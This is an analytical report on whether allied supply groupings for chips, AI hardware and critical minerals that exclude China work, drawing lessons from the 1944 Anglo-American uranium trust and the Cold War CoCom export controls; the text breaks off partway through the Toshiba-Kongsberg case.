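# Allied Supply Groupings for Chips and Critical Minerals: Do They Work When They Exclude a Third Country?

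## How allied supply groupings work and how to judge them

An allied supply grouping is a set of governments that agree to act together on the supply of a good, usually one that their armed forces or main industries need and cannot easily replace. Since 2022, the United States and its partners have formed several to deal with semiconductors (chips), artificial intelligence (AI) hardware and critical minerals, which matter to the economy or defence and whose supply is easy to cut off. The Minerals Security Partnership of 2022 joined 14 countries and the European Union. A wider body, the Forum on Resource Geostrategic Engagement (FORGE), succeeded it in 2026, according to *Renewed Efforts at Multilateralism in the Critical Minerals Sector* (2026), a brief from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future. Pax Silica, which began in December 2025, covers chips, AI hardware and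 minerals.

Most of these groupings deliberately exclude China. The excluded country is the one that a grouping's founders mean to keep out, whether or not their documents name it. Western governments did something similar with uranium in the 1940s and with technology for the Soviet Union and its allies during the Cold War, so there is a record to judge by.

How much a grouping can do depends on which steps of production its members control. Allies control most of the steps in making an AI server but few of those in making a rare-earth magnet.

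### The chain behind an AI server

Data centres install AI servers, the computers that train and run AI models, in racks. *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026), written for the US chip industry's trade association, reports that one rack holds more than 4,500 packaged chips, which account for over 95% of its value. The supply chain for AI servers is therefore mostly a chip supply chain.

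American companies dominate chip design. In a ranking of the ten largest chip design companies by TrendForce, a Taipei market research firm, US firms earned about 92% of the group's 2025 revenue, and Nvidia alone earned 57%. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) reproduces the ranking. Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and wrote the book to argue for partnership with Taiwan, but its market figures come from outside research firms. The ranking omits HiSilicon, the chip arm of China's Huawei, although another list in the book puts its 2024 revenue at $4.8 billion, enough for a place in the top ten. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, includes Huawei with Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD among the largest designers of AI processors.

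Chip-making tools are the machines that turn a design into a chip. According to Tung, US companies had 43.7% of the revenue of the ten largest toolmakers in the third quarter of 2025, Dutch companies 27.7%, Japanese companies 24.1% and the one Chinese company 4.4%. The most important of these machines are lithography scanners, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet scanners that the most advanced chips require. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts ASML's revenue at $27.5 billion in a market of $136.2 billion.

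Fabrication happens in foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan's TSMC had a record 72.5% of the world foundry market in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). South Korea's Samsung had 6.5% and China's SMIC 5.1% in the first quarter. TSMC has opened plants in the United States and Japan, but more than 90% of its capacity was still in Taiwan in late 2025, Tung reports.

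AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung took 50% and 33% of revenue from it in the second quarter of 2026, and the American company Micron took nearly all the rest, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). China's CXMT is not in that ranking, but its share of the overall market for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, rose from 4% to 10% in a year.

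Packaging joins processor and memory into one sealed unit. China is a serious competitor in ordinary packaging. Its firms earned 28.5% of the revenue of the ten largest contract packagers in 2024, compared with 54% for Taiwan's. AI processors need an advanced form of packaging in which TSMC leads, and at the end of 2025 all of TSMC's plants for it were in Taiwan.

Assembly, the last step, has moved the most. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, estimated that Taiwanese companies were on course for 82.6% of world server shipments by early 2025, but many of their factories are now outside Taiwan. Mexico sent the United States $46.9 billion of servers in the first five months of 2026, just behind Taiwan, according to Channel Insider's *Taiwanese Server Makers Turn Mexico Into a Major US AI Hub* (2026). The parts still come largely from Taiwan. Over 90% of the processor modules and boards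 for Nvidia's AI servers came from there in mid-2025, according to Evertiq's *Trump's first onshoring win isn't the iPhone* (2025), and S&P Global (2026) found that Mexico's imports from Taiwan rose 146% in the year to June 2026.

China is weak at most of these steps. The main exception is ordinary packaging, and another is making older types of chip. TrendForce expects China's share of capacity for these chips to grow from about 22% in 2021 to 53% in 2030, and a rack contains many simple chips alongside its processors. Even so, this chain depends most on Taiwan.

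### The chain behind a magnet

The strongest common magnets contain neodymium, iron and boron. They are used in electric car motors, wind turbines, data centres and weapons. Neodymium is one of the rare earths, seventeen metallic elements used in magnets and electronics. Manufacturers often add two others, dysprosium and terbium, to improve the magnets' performance. Both are heavy rare earths, which are the hardest to get outside China.

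In 2024 China mined 60% of the world's rare earths used in magnets, according to *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that studies energy supply. China also produced 91% of the refined output. Refining turns the ore into pure, usable material, and the difficult part is separating the elements, which are so chemically alike that this takes long and specialised processing. Other plants turn the separated oxides into metal and then alloy, and magnet makers press and heat the alloy powder. China made 94% of the finished magnets in 2024, up from about half in 2005.

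Refining has since become slightly less concentrated. The leading supplier's share fell to 85% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026), and could reach 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on time. However, new plants outside China are concentrated in the easier, early stages of the supply chain. By 2035, existing and announced projects there could mine more than 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year, but refine less than 40,000 and turn only about 18,000 into metal, alloy and magnets. Ore from a new Australian or American mine may therefore still have to go to China to be made into magnets.

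### Denial and supply security

A grouping can aim at denial, which means keeping a good or technology from the excluded country. It can also aim at supply security, which means its members can keep getting what they need if the excluded country stops selling. Writers often don't separate the two aims. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity*, for example, Karl Ragas expects that a successful Pax Silica could both curtail China's technological expansion and insulate its members from Chinese interference. Evidence that a grouping has achieved one aim doesn't show that it has achieved the other.

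If the members kept every advanced lithography scanner out of China for ten years, their car makers would still depend on China, which makes 94% of the world's magnets. If the members instead built enough separation plants and magnet factories to supply themselves, China would lose some export sales, but its access to advanced chips would not change.

The aims can also conflict. Denial gives the excluded country a reason to withhold the goods it controls, so if a grouping is strong in chips but weak in magnets, successful denial may leave its members less secure. Building magnet plants before restricting chips would lower that risk, but refineries take years to mature, and the excluded country could buy chipmaking tools without restriction in the meantime.

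### The tools

An export control bans the sale of listed goods abroad or requires a government licence for it. It is the main tool for denying goods to another country, and governments often apply it to dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. One country's control is rarely enough, because a buyer that American toolmakers turn away can try Dutch or Japanese ones.

In pooled buying, members purchase through a single agent or contract so that they do not bid against each other. A pool that buys nearly everything on offer also denies the good to everyone else. A stockpile is a reserve to use when supply stops. The IEA estimates that a stockpile covering a year of exposed magnet rare earth imports for all countries outside China would have a net operating cost of around $200 million.

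Other tools add production outside the excluded country, where plants usually cost more to build and run. A price floor guarantees a producer a minimum price. A buyer or government can pay it, or a tariff on cheaper imports can enforce it at the border. In 2025 the US government gave the American company MP Materials a ten-year floor of $110 a kilogram for a mixture of neodymium and praseodymium. If the market price fell to $70, the company would still receive $110. In an offtake agreement, a buyer commits in advance to take a producer's output. Investors want that commitment before they pay for a plant, but buyers want to see that the plant works before they sign. Governments can resolve this by promising to buy any output that other buyers don't take.

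Joint finance means several members provide loans, equity or guarantees for the same project. Preferential tariffs are import duties that are lower for members than for outsiders. A grouping that adopts them becomes a bloc, because its members trade with each other on better terms than with outsiders.

### Five tests

Five tests make it possible to compare a wartime uranium purchase with a 2026 agreement on AI hardware: coverage, delay, cost, compliance and retaliation.

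Coverage is the share of members' demand that they could meet if the excluded country stopped selling to them. In an invented example, the world refines 1,000 tonnes of a metal a year. The excluded country refines 900 tonnes, uses 700 and sells 200 to the members. The members refine 100 tonnes and use 300. If the sales stop, the members can meet only 100 tonnes of their 300-tonne demand, so coverage is 33%. The table shows what happens as the members build refineries to replace imports and the excluded country's own factories grow.

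| Situation | Members' output (tonnes) | Members' demand (tonnes) | World output (tonnes) | Members' share of world output | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 10% | 33% |
| Members add a refinery | 200 | 300 | 1,000 | 20% | 67% |
| Excluded country doubles its own use | 200 | 300 | 1,700 | 12% | 67% |
| Members add a second refinery | 300 | 300 | 1,700 | 18% | 100% |

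World output is the wrong denominator for judging members' safety because it includes what the excluded country uses at home, which members never have to replace. When the excluded country doubles its own use, the members' share of world output drops from 20% to 12%, but they are as safe as before. The excluded country then refines 82% of the world's metal, yet it could stop exporting without leaving any member factory short.

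Comparing a grouping's supply with China's does not show whether it would meet its members' needs. Resources for the Future adds up the cobalt refineries that possible FORGE members plan to open before 2030, gets roughly 37,000 to 40,000 tonnes against China's 175,000, and correctly concludes that the projects will not seriously challenge China's dominance. But whether a battery maker in Finland or Japan would have cobalt also depends on the members' own demand, which the comparison leaves out.

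World share still matters because a dominant producer can push prices so low that members' plants close and coverage disappears. Resources for the Future cites Jervois Global, the parent of a Finnish cobalt project. The company announced bankruptcy in 2025 after a Chinese-backed mine in the Democratic Republic of Congo helped drive down the price of cobalt.

For rare earths, the IEA measures supply against demand outside China, which is close to the right denominator. It expects existing plants and their planned expansions to cover about 50% of that demand in mining, 25% in refining and well below 20% in magnets by 2035. The weakest step limits supply to buyers who need finished magnets, so their coverage stays below 20% however many mines open. Output also counts only if members can get it. The Australian company Lynas has reserved 75% of its heavy rare earth oxides for Japanese industry,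 which improves Japan's coverage but does little for that of the United States.

Delay is the extra time that the excluded country needs to obtain or make a good because of denial. Measuring it requires guessing when the country would have obtained or made the good without denial. Denial slows the country by cutting off foreign machines, but it also helps local toolmakers by reducing competition. TechInsights reports that Chinese equipment makers benefited as foreign suppliers pulled back after the US-led restrictions. This test does not apply to groupings that never attempted denial.

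Cost is what members pay in subsidies, higher prices and lost sales. Denial can be expensive for the companies that must stop selling. China bought about $11 billion of the $36.6 billion of chip-making tools sold worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, according to industry figures in Tung. Supply security can cost car buyers little but magnet makers a lot. Rare earths make up around 40% of a magnet's cost but less than 1% of a vehicle's value, according to the IEA. If their price doubled, a car would cost less than 1% more, but a magnet maker's costs would rise by around 40% while a Chinese competitor's stayed the same. Governments therefore tend to end up paying.

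Compliance means that members kept to the agreement. Resources for the Future describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by breaking a deal that the others keep. If members agree on a common price floor, each can win orders for its own industry by quietly selling below it. Members may also put their own needs first without breaking the agreement. The European Union aims to process over 40% of its yearly consumption of strategic minerals at home by 2030, and plants built for that purpose may have little to spare for the United States or Japan.

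Retaliation is a measure that the excluded country takes in response to a grouping or its members' restrictions. The damage can far exceed the value of the goods withheld. After China began to require export licences for seven heavy rare earths and related magnets in April 2025, some car makers abroad cut or stopped production because they ran short of magnets. The IEA estimates that full use of the wider controls China announced that October would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That figure is the value of the goods exposed, not a forecast of losses. It is often unclear whether a measure is a response to the grouping, one member's tariffs or something else.

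### Why cause is hard to prove

A grouping may do well on these tests for reasons that have little to do with its own work, because prices, wars and national subsidies also change while it operates. All three changed in 2025 and 2026. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) describes how conflict in the Middle East, which produces a quarter of the world's sulphur, raised the cost of the acid that refiners use to process copper, nickel, cobalt and rare earths. Volatile prices helped cut investment in critical minerals by 9% in 2025. Governments more than quadrupled their public finance commitments in two years, to $65 billion.

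The fall in the leading refiner's share of rare earth refining, from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, shows how hard it is to tell whether a grouping caused a change in supply. The fall came while the Minerals Security Partnership was active, so an organiser could fairly cite it. But the IEA attributes it to new projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia, where Lynas has its separation plant. Japanese public money had backed Lynas since 2011, more than a decade before the partnership existed.

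The partnership covered critical minerals in general, yet between 2023 and 2025 almost all the growth in refined nickel, graphite and manganese came from the leading supplier. Rare earths were the exception, which the IEA attributes to targeted policy and investment support. Funding for particular plants seems to explain the difference better than membership of a grouping does, although a comparison of four minerals over two years is too limited to be conclusive.

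## The Anglo-American uranium trust, 1944 to the 1950s

The Combined Development Trust's results are easier to trace than those of the Minerals Security Partnership because only two governments ran it and it dealt in only two metals, uranium and thorium. Its founders wanted to secure their own supply and deny supply to other countries. Both metals are sources of bomb fuel. Separation plants can extract uranium-235, the rare explosive form of uranium, and reactors can turn some of the rest into plutonium, another explosive material. Reactors can also make bomb fuel from thorium.

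Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the agreement creating the Combined Development Trust on 13 June 1944. The Trust answered to the Combined Policy Committee, on which the United States, Britain and Canada had seats. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, chaired the Trust. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), Groves wanted to get ore for the project and to stop other countries from getting it. His main concern was the Soviet Union, although it was still an ally against Germany.

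### Buying the ore

Groves first had to find out where the ore was. Staff on a secret survey, code-named the Murray Hill Area project, read tens of thousands of documents and compiled information on more than fifty countries. To keep the spending from Congress, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account, from which he paid for the survey and the purchases. The secrecy lasted until a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the American programme in 1947. Lilienthal recorded in *Memorandum by the Chairman-Designate of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* that he and his fellow commissioners told a British diplomat that the law now obliged them to inform Congress.

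The richest known mine was Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo. Its best ore was about 65% uranium oxide, when 0.03% was considered good at most mines. The Belgian company Union Minière had closed it in 1937 because there was little demand for uranium. Belgium's foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, set out the terms for reopening it on 26 September 1944, in a letter published as *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador*. The company would deliver ore containing about 3.44 million pounds (1,560 tonnes) of oxide, and the Trust promised to take it all. Washington and London would help the company get the materials to reopen the mine, and they got first refusal on all Congolese uranium and thorium until ten years after the contract ended.

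In modern terms this was an offtake agreement with an option on everything that came later, and the seller had some bargaining power. When the Trust negotiated two more contracts in 1945, the company's sales arm insisted on tying the price to gold. American law did not allow that, so Britain accepted a gold clause on its share and the United States paid a 15% premium on its own. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* record this arrangement. They also record that mining of thorium-bearing sand had stopped in Travancore, a princely state in India, where the British controlled exports. The Trust was trying to gain complete control of Portugal's uranium, and Brazil had signed an agreement covering its thorium sands.

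Groves told the committee that the Trust's policy was to secure exclusive control of all deposits "wherever they might be situated". He also wanted to mine the high-grade ore as fast as possible and hoped to exhaust the Congo deposits within ten years, since no one else could obtain ore already in American warehouses.

### Groves's forecast

On 3 December 1945 Groves summarised the survey in a letter to the committee's chairman, Secretary of War Robert Patterson, published as *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*. He reported that the "Trust group of nations" controlled 97% of the uranium output of the countries then producing it, and about 65% of the world's thorium. South Africa, in the British Empire, had 60% of the large, lower-grade deposits fit for early development, and Sweden had the rest.

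By Groves's figures, the Trust's group had only 35% of the low-grade ore that a country might develop ten or more years later if it ignored cost. That share was in the United States and India, and Russia and Argentina had the other 65%.

Groves did not think this mattered much. He judged Russia's resources "far inferior" to those of the Trust's group, and thought that in all probability it could not use them "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". The committee heard that developing such ore would take a revolution in extraction technique, and Groves said there was no evidence of high-grade deposits in the Soviet Union. He conceded that complete control of the world's uranium and thorium was impossible, and he called all his figures rough approximations. He also assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons.

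### Where the Soviet uranium came from

The Soviet Union started from very little. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) reports that in spring 1945 the secret police, who ran the mines, counted only 430 tons of available ore. The Central Asian mines had 565 workers that April, and donkeys and sometimes camels carried the ore out of the Pamir Mountains, according to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), which draws on Russian publications from after the Soviet collapse.

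The Soviet Union filled its first gap with German stocks. In 1945 Soviet specialists in occupied Germany found about 100 tons of uranium compounds, some of which the Germans had taken from Belgium. This was roughly Groves's minimum working stock, though the compounds contained less than 100 tons of metal. The Soviet Union had this material before Groves wrote his letter. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet project, put 45 tons of uranium into his first reactor and started it on 25 December 1946.

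Mining then grew quickly. Shamberg gives the uranium content of Soviet supplies from the country's own mines in Central Asia and from the Eastern European countries it dominated. The two columns may measure uranium at slightly different stages of processing, so the totals are approximate.

| Year | Central Asia (tons) | East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland (tons) | Total (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
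| 1946 | no figure | 60 | no figure |
| 1947 | 66 | 209 | 275 |
| 1948 | 136 | 447 | 583 |
| 1949 | 200 | 979 | 1,179 |
| 1950 | 258 | 1,623 | 1,881 |

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. That year, Western governments began coordinating wider controls on technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom.

### Why the forecast failed

Groves was right about the quality of Soviet ore. In 1950 the Central Asian plants processed 588,400 tons of it to get 258 tons of uranium, or less than half a kilogram per ton. A ton of the best Congo ore held more than a thousand times as much. According to Mellor, the Soviet Union did not find a rich, secure deposit of its own until 1963 or begin to mine it on an industrial scale until 1968.

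He was wrong to treat high cost as a barrier. A mining company leaves poor ore in the ground when extraction costs more than the metal will fetch, but Stalin was weighing the cost against the danger of having no bomb while the United States had many. He told Boris Chirkov, the new director of the Central Asian mines, that the task was equal to a wartime effort and that he would get all the help and powers he needed. By the start of 1950 the mining enterprise employed more than 18,000 people. The secret police also forced labour-camp prisoners to work in the mines and mills.

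A bomb programme also needs little uranium by the standards of industrial metals, so a large state could easily afford to produce it very inefficiently. Shamberg reports that Soviet plants recovered plutonium equal to only 0.01% of the reactor uranium they processed. At that rate, six kilograms of plutonium, about what the Nagasaki bomb contained, would take 60 tons of uranium. At the 1948 yield, that meant mining and treating about 110,000 tons of Central Asian ore, which was less than six months' work for the enterprise.

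Cost was only part of the mistake. Between 1947 and 1950 more than three quarters of the uranium in Shamberg's figures came from Eastern Europe, and that share grew every year. Groves's letter did not mention Czechoslovakia or Germany, perhaps because Czechoslovakia's mines had yielded only 15 to 20 tons of oxide a year before the war. The war had left the Soviet Union in control of these deposits, so the Trust could not have bought them at any price. Stalin's willingness to pay explains the mines in Central Asia, but not most of the tonnage.

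### Did the Trust delay the Soviet bomb?

The Soviet test came much sooner than Americans expected. In the foreword to Shamberg's study, Colonel Raymond Franck writes that early Cold War strategy implicitly assumed the Soviet Union was about a decade from a usable weapon. But the mistaken forecast doesn't show when the test would have happened without the Trust.

Mellor thinks the uranium shortage stalled the Soviet programme in the first years after the war, "but not for long". She also sees a lasting disadvantage, because the East European mines lay on the front line of the Cold War, and she links Soviet parity in nuclear weapons in the 1970s to the Siberian deposit found in 1963. Shamberg puts more weight on the Soviet recovery. He writes that there was soon enough ore to sustain research and begin work on industrial reactors, and that the country eventually built the world's most powerful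 uranium industry. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History dates the end of the early shortage to 1948, when mines were producing enough for industrial-scale enrichment.

Neither historian estimates how much the Trust contributed to the Soviet uranium shortage. Mellor traces the shortage mainly to Soviet policy before the war, which left scientists to do the prospecting and plead for funding. When Germany invaded in 1941, three years before the Trust was formed, they had still not found a promising deposit.

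A lack of ore could have delayed the Soviet programme by at most three years, from mid-1945 to mid-1948. The first reactor for producing plutonium started in June 1948, and Shamberg describes the problems after that as breakdowns, which shut the reactor from January to March 1949, and difficult chemistry. Much of the three years would have passed anyway, because design of the reactor began only in March 1946 and construction took until 1948. The Trust also caused a delay only if it kept Moscow from ore it would otherwise have bought. Even without the Trust, a Belgian government that wanted uranium under "effective control for the protection of civilization" might have refused to sell Moscow any. The Trust may have delayed the Soviet programme by some months, but a delay of several years is very unlikely.

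Secrecy did little to help the trust. Donald Maclean, a diplomat at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948, was a Soviet agent, and the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947) list him as present that February. Groves and his colleagues, meanwhile, had little idea how much uranium the Soviet Union was mining.

### Supplying the members

The Trust did much better at supply. By the end of 1946 the Manhattan Project had acquired about 9,100 tonnes of uranium oxide, more than two thirds of it from the Congo. In 1947 the United States obtained 1,440 tons of uranium concentrate from the Congo, 137 from Canada and none from its own territory, according to The Conversation's *How a rich uranium mine thrust the Congo into the centre*, an extract from *Spies in the Congo*. In 1951 it obtained 3,686 tons, including 2,792 from the Congo. Without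 Congolese uranium, American bomb production would have been far smaller.

Supply still fell short of American plans. The programme would need 9,150 tons of concentrate a year at full operation, and receipts in 1953 were less than half of that. Concern about shortages faded only in the late 1950s, when prospectors had found uranium in many other places and engineers had better ways of using low-grade ore.

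Relying on one mine also created military and political problems for the United States. After the Korean War began in 1950, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff planned to seize parts of the Congo if the Soviet Union occupied Belgium. They approved $7 million of equipment for extra Belgian troops in the mining province, and the CIA placed an informant there. In the same year, the United States and Britain agreed to buy all of South Africa's uranium. By 1953, these dealings with a government that had introduced apartheid were a political embarrassment to the United States.

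### Who got the ore

During the war all the Trust's ore went to the United States, under a Combined Policy Committee decision that covered only weapons for use "against the common enemy". Britain wanted a new rule for peacetime. In 1946 the British members of the committee proposed half for the United States and half for Britain and Canada together, because the partners had paid for the Trust in equal halves (State Department, *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee*). In July the partners agreed to split all new ore equally between the United States and Britain for the time being.

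This was fair on paper but did not match each country's needs. Britain had barely begun its own programme and built up far more ore than it could use, while the American programme ran short. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by the State Department's atomic energy adviser, Gordon Arneson, describes how this quarrel became tied to one over sharing information. Prime Minister Clement Attlee complained that the Americans cooperated on raw materials, where they gained, but were much less willing to share the information Britain needed for its reactors. President Harry Truman replied that he had promised to share only basic science. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then restricted information sharing further.

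By late 1947 many in Congress wanted to make uranium a condition of aid under the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe. Robert Lovett, the acting Secretary of State, opposed this. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947) record his argument that no British government could give up an asset so important to its security for a sum that would do little to ease its financial crisis.

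The two sides settled in January 1948, and the Trust became the Combined Development Agency. The United States got most of the ore from then on. If the American reserve fell below a year's needs, the Agency would earmark ore from Britain's stocks to cover the gap, and if it fell below seven months' needs, Britain would ship the ore. In return, the United States agreed to exchange information with Britain in nine fields. In July Lovett told colleagues that the United States had achieved its raw-material aims "most handsomely", according to the State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the American Members* (1948). Arneson admitted that the United States was sharing less information than Britain would have liked.

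Belgium had even less leverage once it had signed. Clause 9a of the 1944 agreement promised it a share "on equitable terms" in any commercial use of the ore for energy, but Belgium had agreed not to use the ore for energy itself without American and British consent. In February 1947 Secretary of State George Marshall said privately that Washington's objection over the clause rested mainly on restrictions in American law. In May the State Department argued that research was not yet advanced enough for the clause to apply. Spaak also wanted to know whether he could make the agreement public. By 1948 he was under pressure at home from the Communists and the far right, and the Americans decided to offer talks on radioisotopes, radioactive materials used in fields such as medicine and research, as a "prop" for his position.

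The agreement was still secret in August 1949, when Belgium's new prime minister, Gaston Eyskens, told the Senate that no secret treaty forced Belgium to reserve Congo uranium for a foreign power. His statement, reported in the news article *Disposal Of Congo Uranium Ore*, was misleading at best, since the United States and Britain held first refusal on all the uranium. Talks on a replacement agreement opened in Washington in January 1950, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Britain, U.S., And Belgium Begin Talks*.

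Belgium kept delivering uranium throughout. By the late 1950s the buyers had so much from other sources that they expected to let the Congo contract lapse at the end of 1960. Union Minière had already sealed the Shinkolobwe mine with concrete when the Congo became independent that June.

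## CoCom: Western controls on technology for the Soviet bloc, 1949–1994

From 1949 Western governments tried to keep a long list of industrial goods from the Soviet Union by refusing to sell them, whereas the uranium trust had tried to deny it one raw material by buying up the supply. The governments coordinated their controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 and lasted until 1994. By the late 1980s its members were the United States, Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. CoCom had no programme to secure its members' own supplies, although the United States bought manganese, which steelmakers need, from the Soviet Union.

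### An agreement without a treaty

No treaty bound CoCom's members. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, calls CoCom a "gentlemen's agreement" whose decisions were recommendations to governments. It could not punish members that ignored them. It kept its lists and proceedings secret, partly to shield governments from opposition at home. About a dozen permanent staff ran it on roughly $500,000 a year.

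The members agreed on three lists, covering atomic energy, munitions and dual-use goods. The dual-use list included goods used mainly in weapons production, goods containing know-how that would directly help that production, and goods whose scarcity in the Soviet bloc was holding that production back.

A company that wanted to sell a listed machine to a Soviet factory applied to its own government. For the less sensitive half of the dual-use list, the government could decide alone. For the rest, it had to ask CoCom for an exception, and a single objection from another member blocked the sale. Only national customs officers and police enforced the controls. For sales to friendly countries, exporters could ask the buyer's government for a certificate promising that the goods would not go on to the Soviet bloc.

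Members also had to agree unanimously to take an item off the list. A panel of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, criticised this rule in *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, part of a 1987 report. The panel accepted that new controls should need everyone's agreement, but argued that if one country could keep an old control in place, the others would support it only in words and enforce it laxly.

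The United States had more leverage in the early years because Western Europe needed its aid. The Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951, known as the Battle Act, denied aid to any country that let strategic goods go to the embargoed communist states. The Foreign Operations Administration, which administered the act, explained in *East-West Trade Trends*, a 1954 report to Congress, that it treated goods as strategic if they would add significantly to the Soviet bloc's power to make war. The agency admitted that two equally competent experts could disagree about an item. CoCom members embargoed some goods, limited the quantity of others and only monitored the rest.

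The United States restricted its own trade much more. Its exports to communist countries fell from more than $173 million a quarter in 1947 to less than $150,000 in the last quarter of 1951, according to a statement by the US Commerce Secretary in The Press (1952), a New Zealand newspaper. It did not expect its allies to match these restrictions. A 1951 State Department policy paper advised officials to press Western Europe for tighter controls, but to take political feasibility and cost into account.

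### Disputes between members

The Europeans had more trade to lose than the Americans. In the early 1980s, East-West trade made up 1.7% of American exports but between 2% and 6% of the trade of the larger West European countries, according to figures in Wrubel. The United States also controlled more goods, with only 124 of the 214 categories on its own list matching CoCom's.

The allies objected most to American re-export controls. A company in West Germany or Japan that had bought certain American goods needed permission from Washington before selling them to a third country. No other member claimed such a power, and some West Europeans called it technological imperialism. The National Academies' panel found on visits to Europe and Asia that most trading partners saw the rule as a violation of their sovereignty. The panel concluded in *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel* that foreign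 companies complied very poorly and had a reason to buy from non-American suppliers instead.

Exceptions caused suspicion on all sides. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, applied to ship ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington refused at first because the presses could help Soviet aircraft makers. It changed its mind when it learned that the Soviet Union could get similar machines from France, and took the case to CoCom. CoCom turned the request down because France had never admitted to selling any. The American company lost the sale, and investigators found that French companies had exported such presses to the Soviet Union without asking CoCom. According to Wrubel, Washington overlooked such evasions until the Toshiba case because it feared breaking up the committee.

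The United States asked for most of the exceptions. Its allies often took this as an attempt to get into the market first, while Americans took it as proof that they followed the rules more strictly. The National Academies' panel looked for evidence that Washington had used the process for commercial advantage and found none.

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States persuaded the other members to stop granting exceptions for exports to the Soviet Union. In January 1982 CoCom held its first ministerial meeting in 25 years. Members later added chip-making tools, robotics and some machine tools to the list, and settled a ten-year argument over computers by lifting controls on the simpler ones. They did so while the other members were quarrelling with Washington over its embargo on the Siberian gas pipeline, which was an American foreign-policy sanction, not a CoCom control.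 The panel found no serious disagreement on the principle of keeping military technology from Moscow.

The controls hurt American exporters, but nobody measured the harm well. The panel called its evidence "limited but specific". Companies lost orders while they waited for licences, smaller ones gave up exporting, and foreign customers chose suppliers whose governments were less likely to interfere. US law required the Commerce Department to lift controls on goods that buyers could easily get elsewhere. In four years the responsible office made 20 assessments and found in the exporter's favour in three.

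### Theft and diversion

In 1981 a KGB officer code-named Farewell gave the West documents on how Moscow acquired foreign technology. According to the documents, the system employed tens of thousands of people, and a military-industrial commission collected requests from the ministries and passed them to the intelligence services and other buyers.

According to *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, another chapter of the National Academies' 1987 report, the Soviet system for acquiring Western technology fully met more than 3,500 requests from 1976 to 1980, about half the total. By Soviet estimates, about 70% of the items acquired in the West were under export control. The share was much the same in the next five years, when Western controls were tighter. The panel warned that Soviet officials had reason to exaggerate their successes to their superiors.

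Western intelligence officials thought espionage was the Soviet bloc's most valuable channel for getting Western technology, and export controls cannot stop a spy from copying a document. CoCom was supposed to solve the problem of diversion, the illegal shipment of unclassified goods to a forbidden user. Richard Mueller, a West German, ran one of the best-known diversion networks and at one point had more than 75 front companies in Western Europe and the United States. Between 1978 and 1983 he used such companies to send the Soviet Union computers and chip-making tools worth many millions of dollars.

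In late 1983 Mueller tried to send the Soviet Union seven large VAX computers, made by Digital Equipment Corporation, which Soviet engineers wanted for designing chips. Mueller's front companies in South Africa and West Germany bought the machines in the United States, so the sale looked like ordinary trade within the West. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment, but some of it reached the Soviet Union.

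CoCom was weakest against diversion and legal purchases in third countries. Customs officers were reluctant to open sealed goods in transit without strong evidence, and few members checked on buyers in other Western countries. Controlled goods passed through neutral states such as Austria, Sweden and Switzerland, which also supplied similar goods. By 1990 diversion and legal purchases in third countries accounted for most successful Soviet acquisitions, according to the National Academies' *Evidence on the Acquisition of Sensitive Western Technology* (1991). Even before CoCom lifted controls on most personal computers in 1990, a Soviet buyer could legally get one from Taiwan or South Korea if it contained no controlled American parts.

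### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The most damaging known breach involved companies in two member states and no third country. It began after John Walker, an American who sold US Navy secrets to the KGB, alerted Moscow that the Americans could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. Quieter propellers needed very precisely shaped blades, so the Soviet Union looked to the West for machines that could cut them.

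Early in 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. In 1981 the parties negotiated five contracts. Toshiba Machine would supply four milling machines that could move a cutting tool along nine axes at once, and Kongsberg Trade, part of a Norwegian state-owned arms company, would provide the computers to guide them. The Japanese trading house C. Itoh would handle the export, and Wako Koeki would get a finder's fee.

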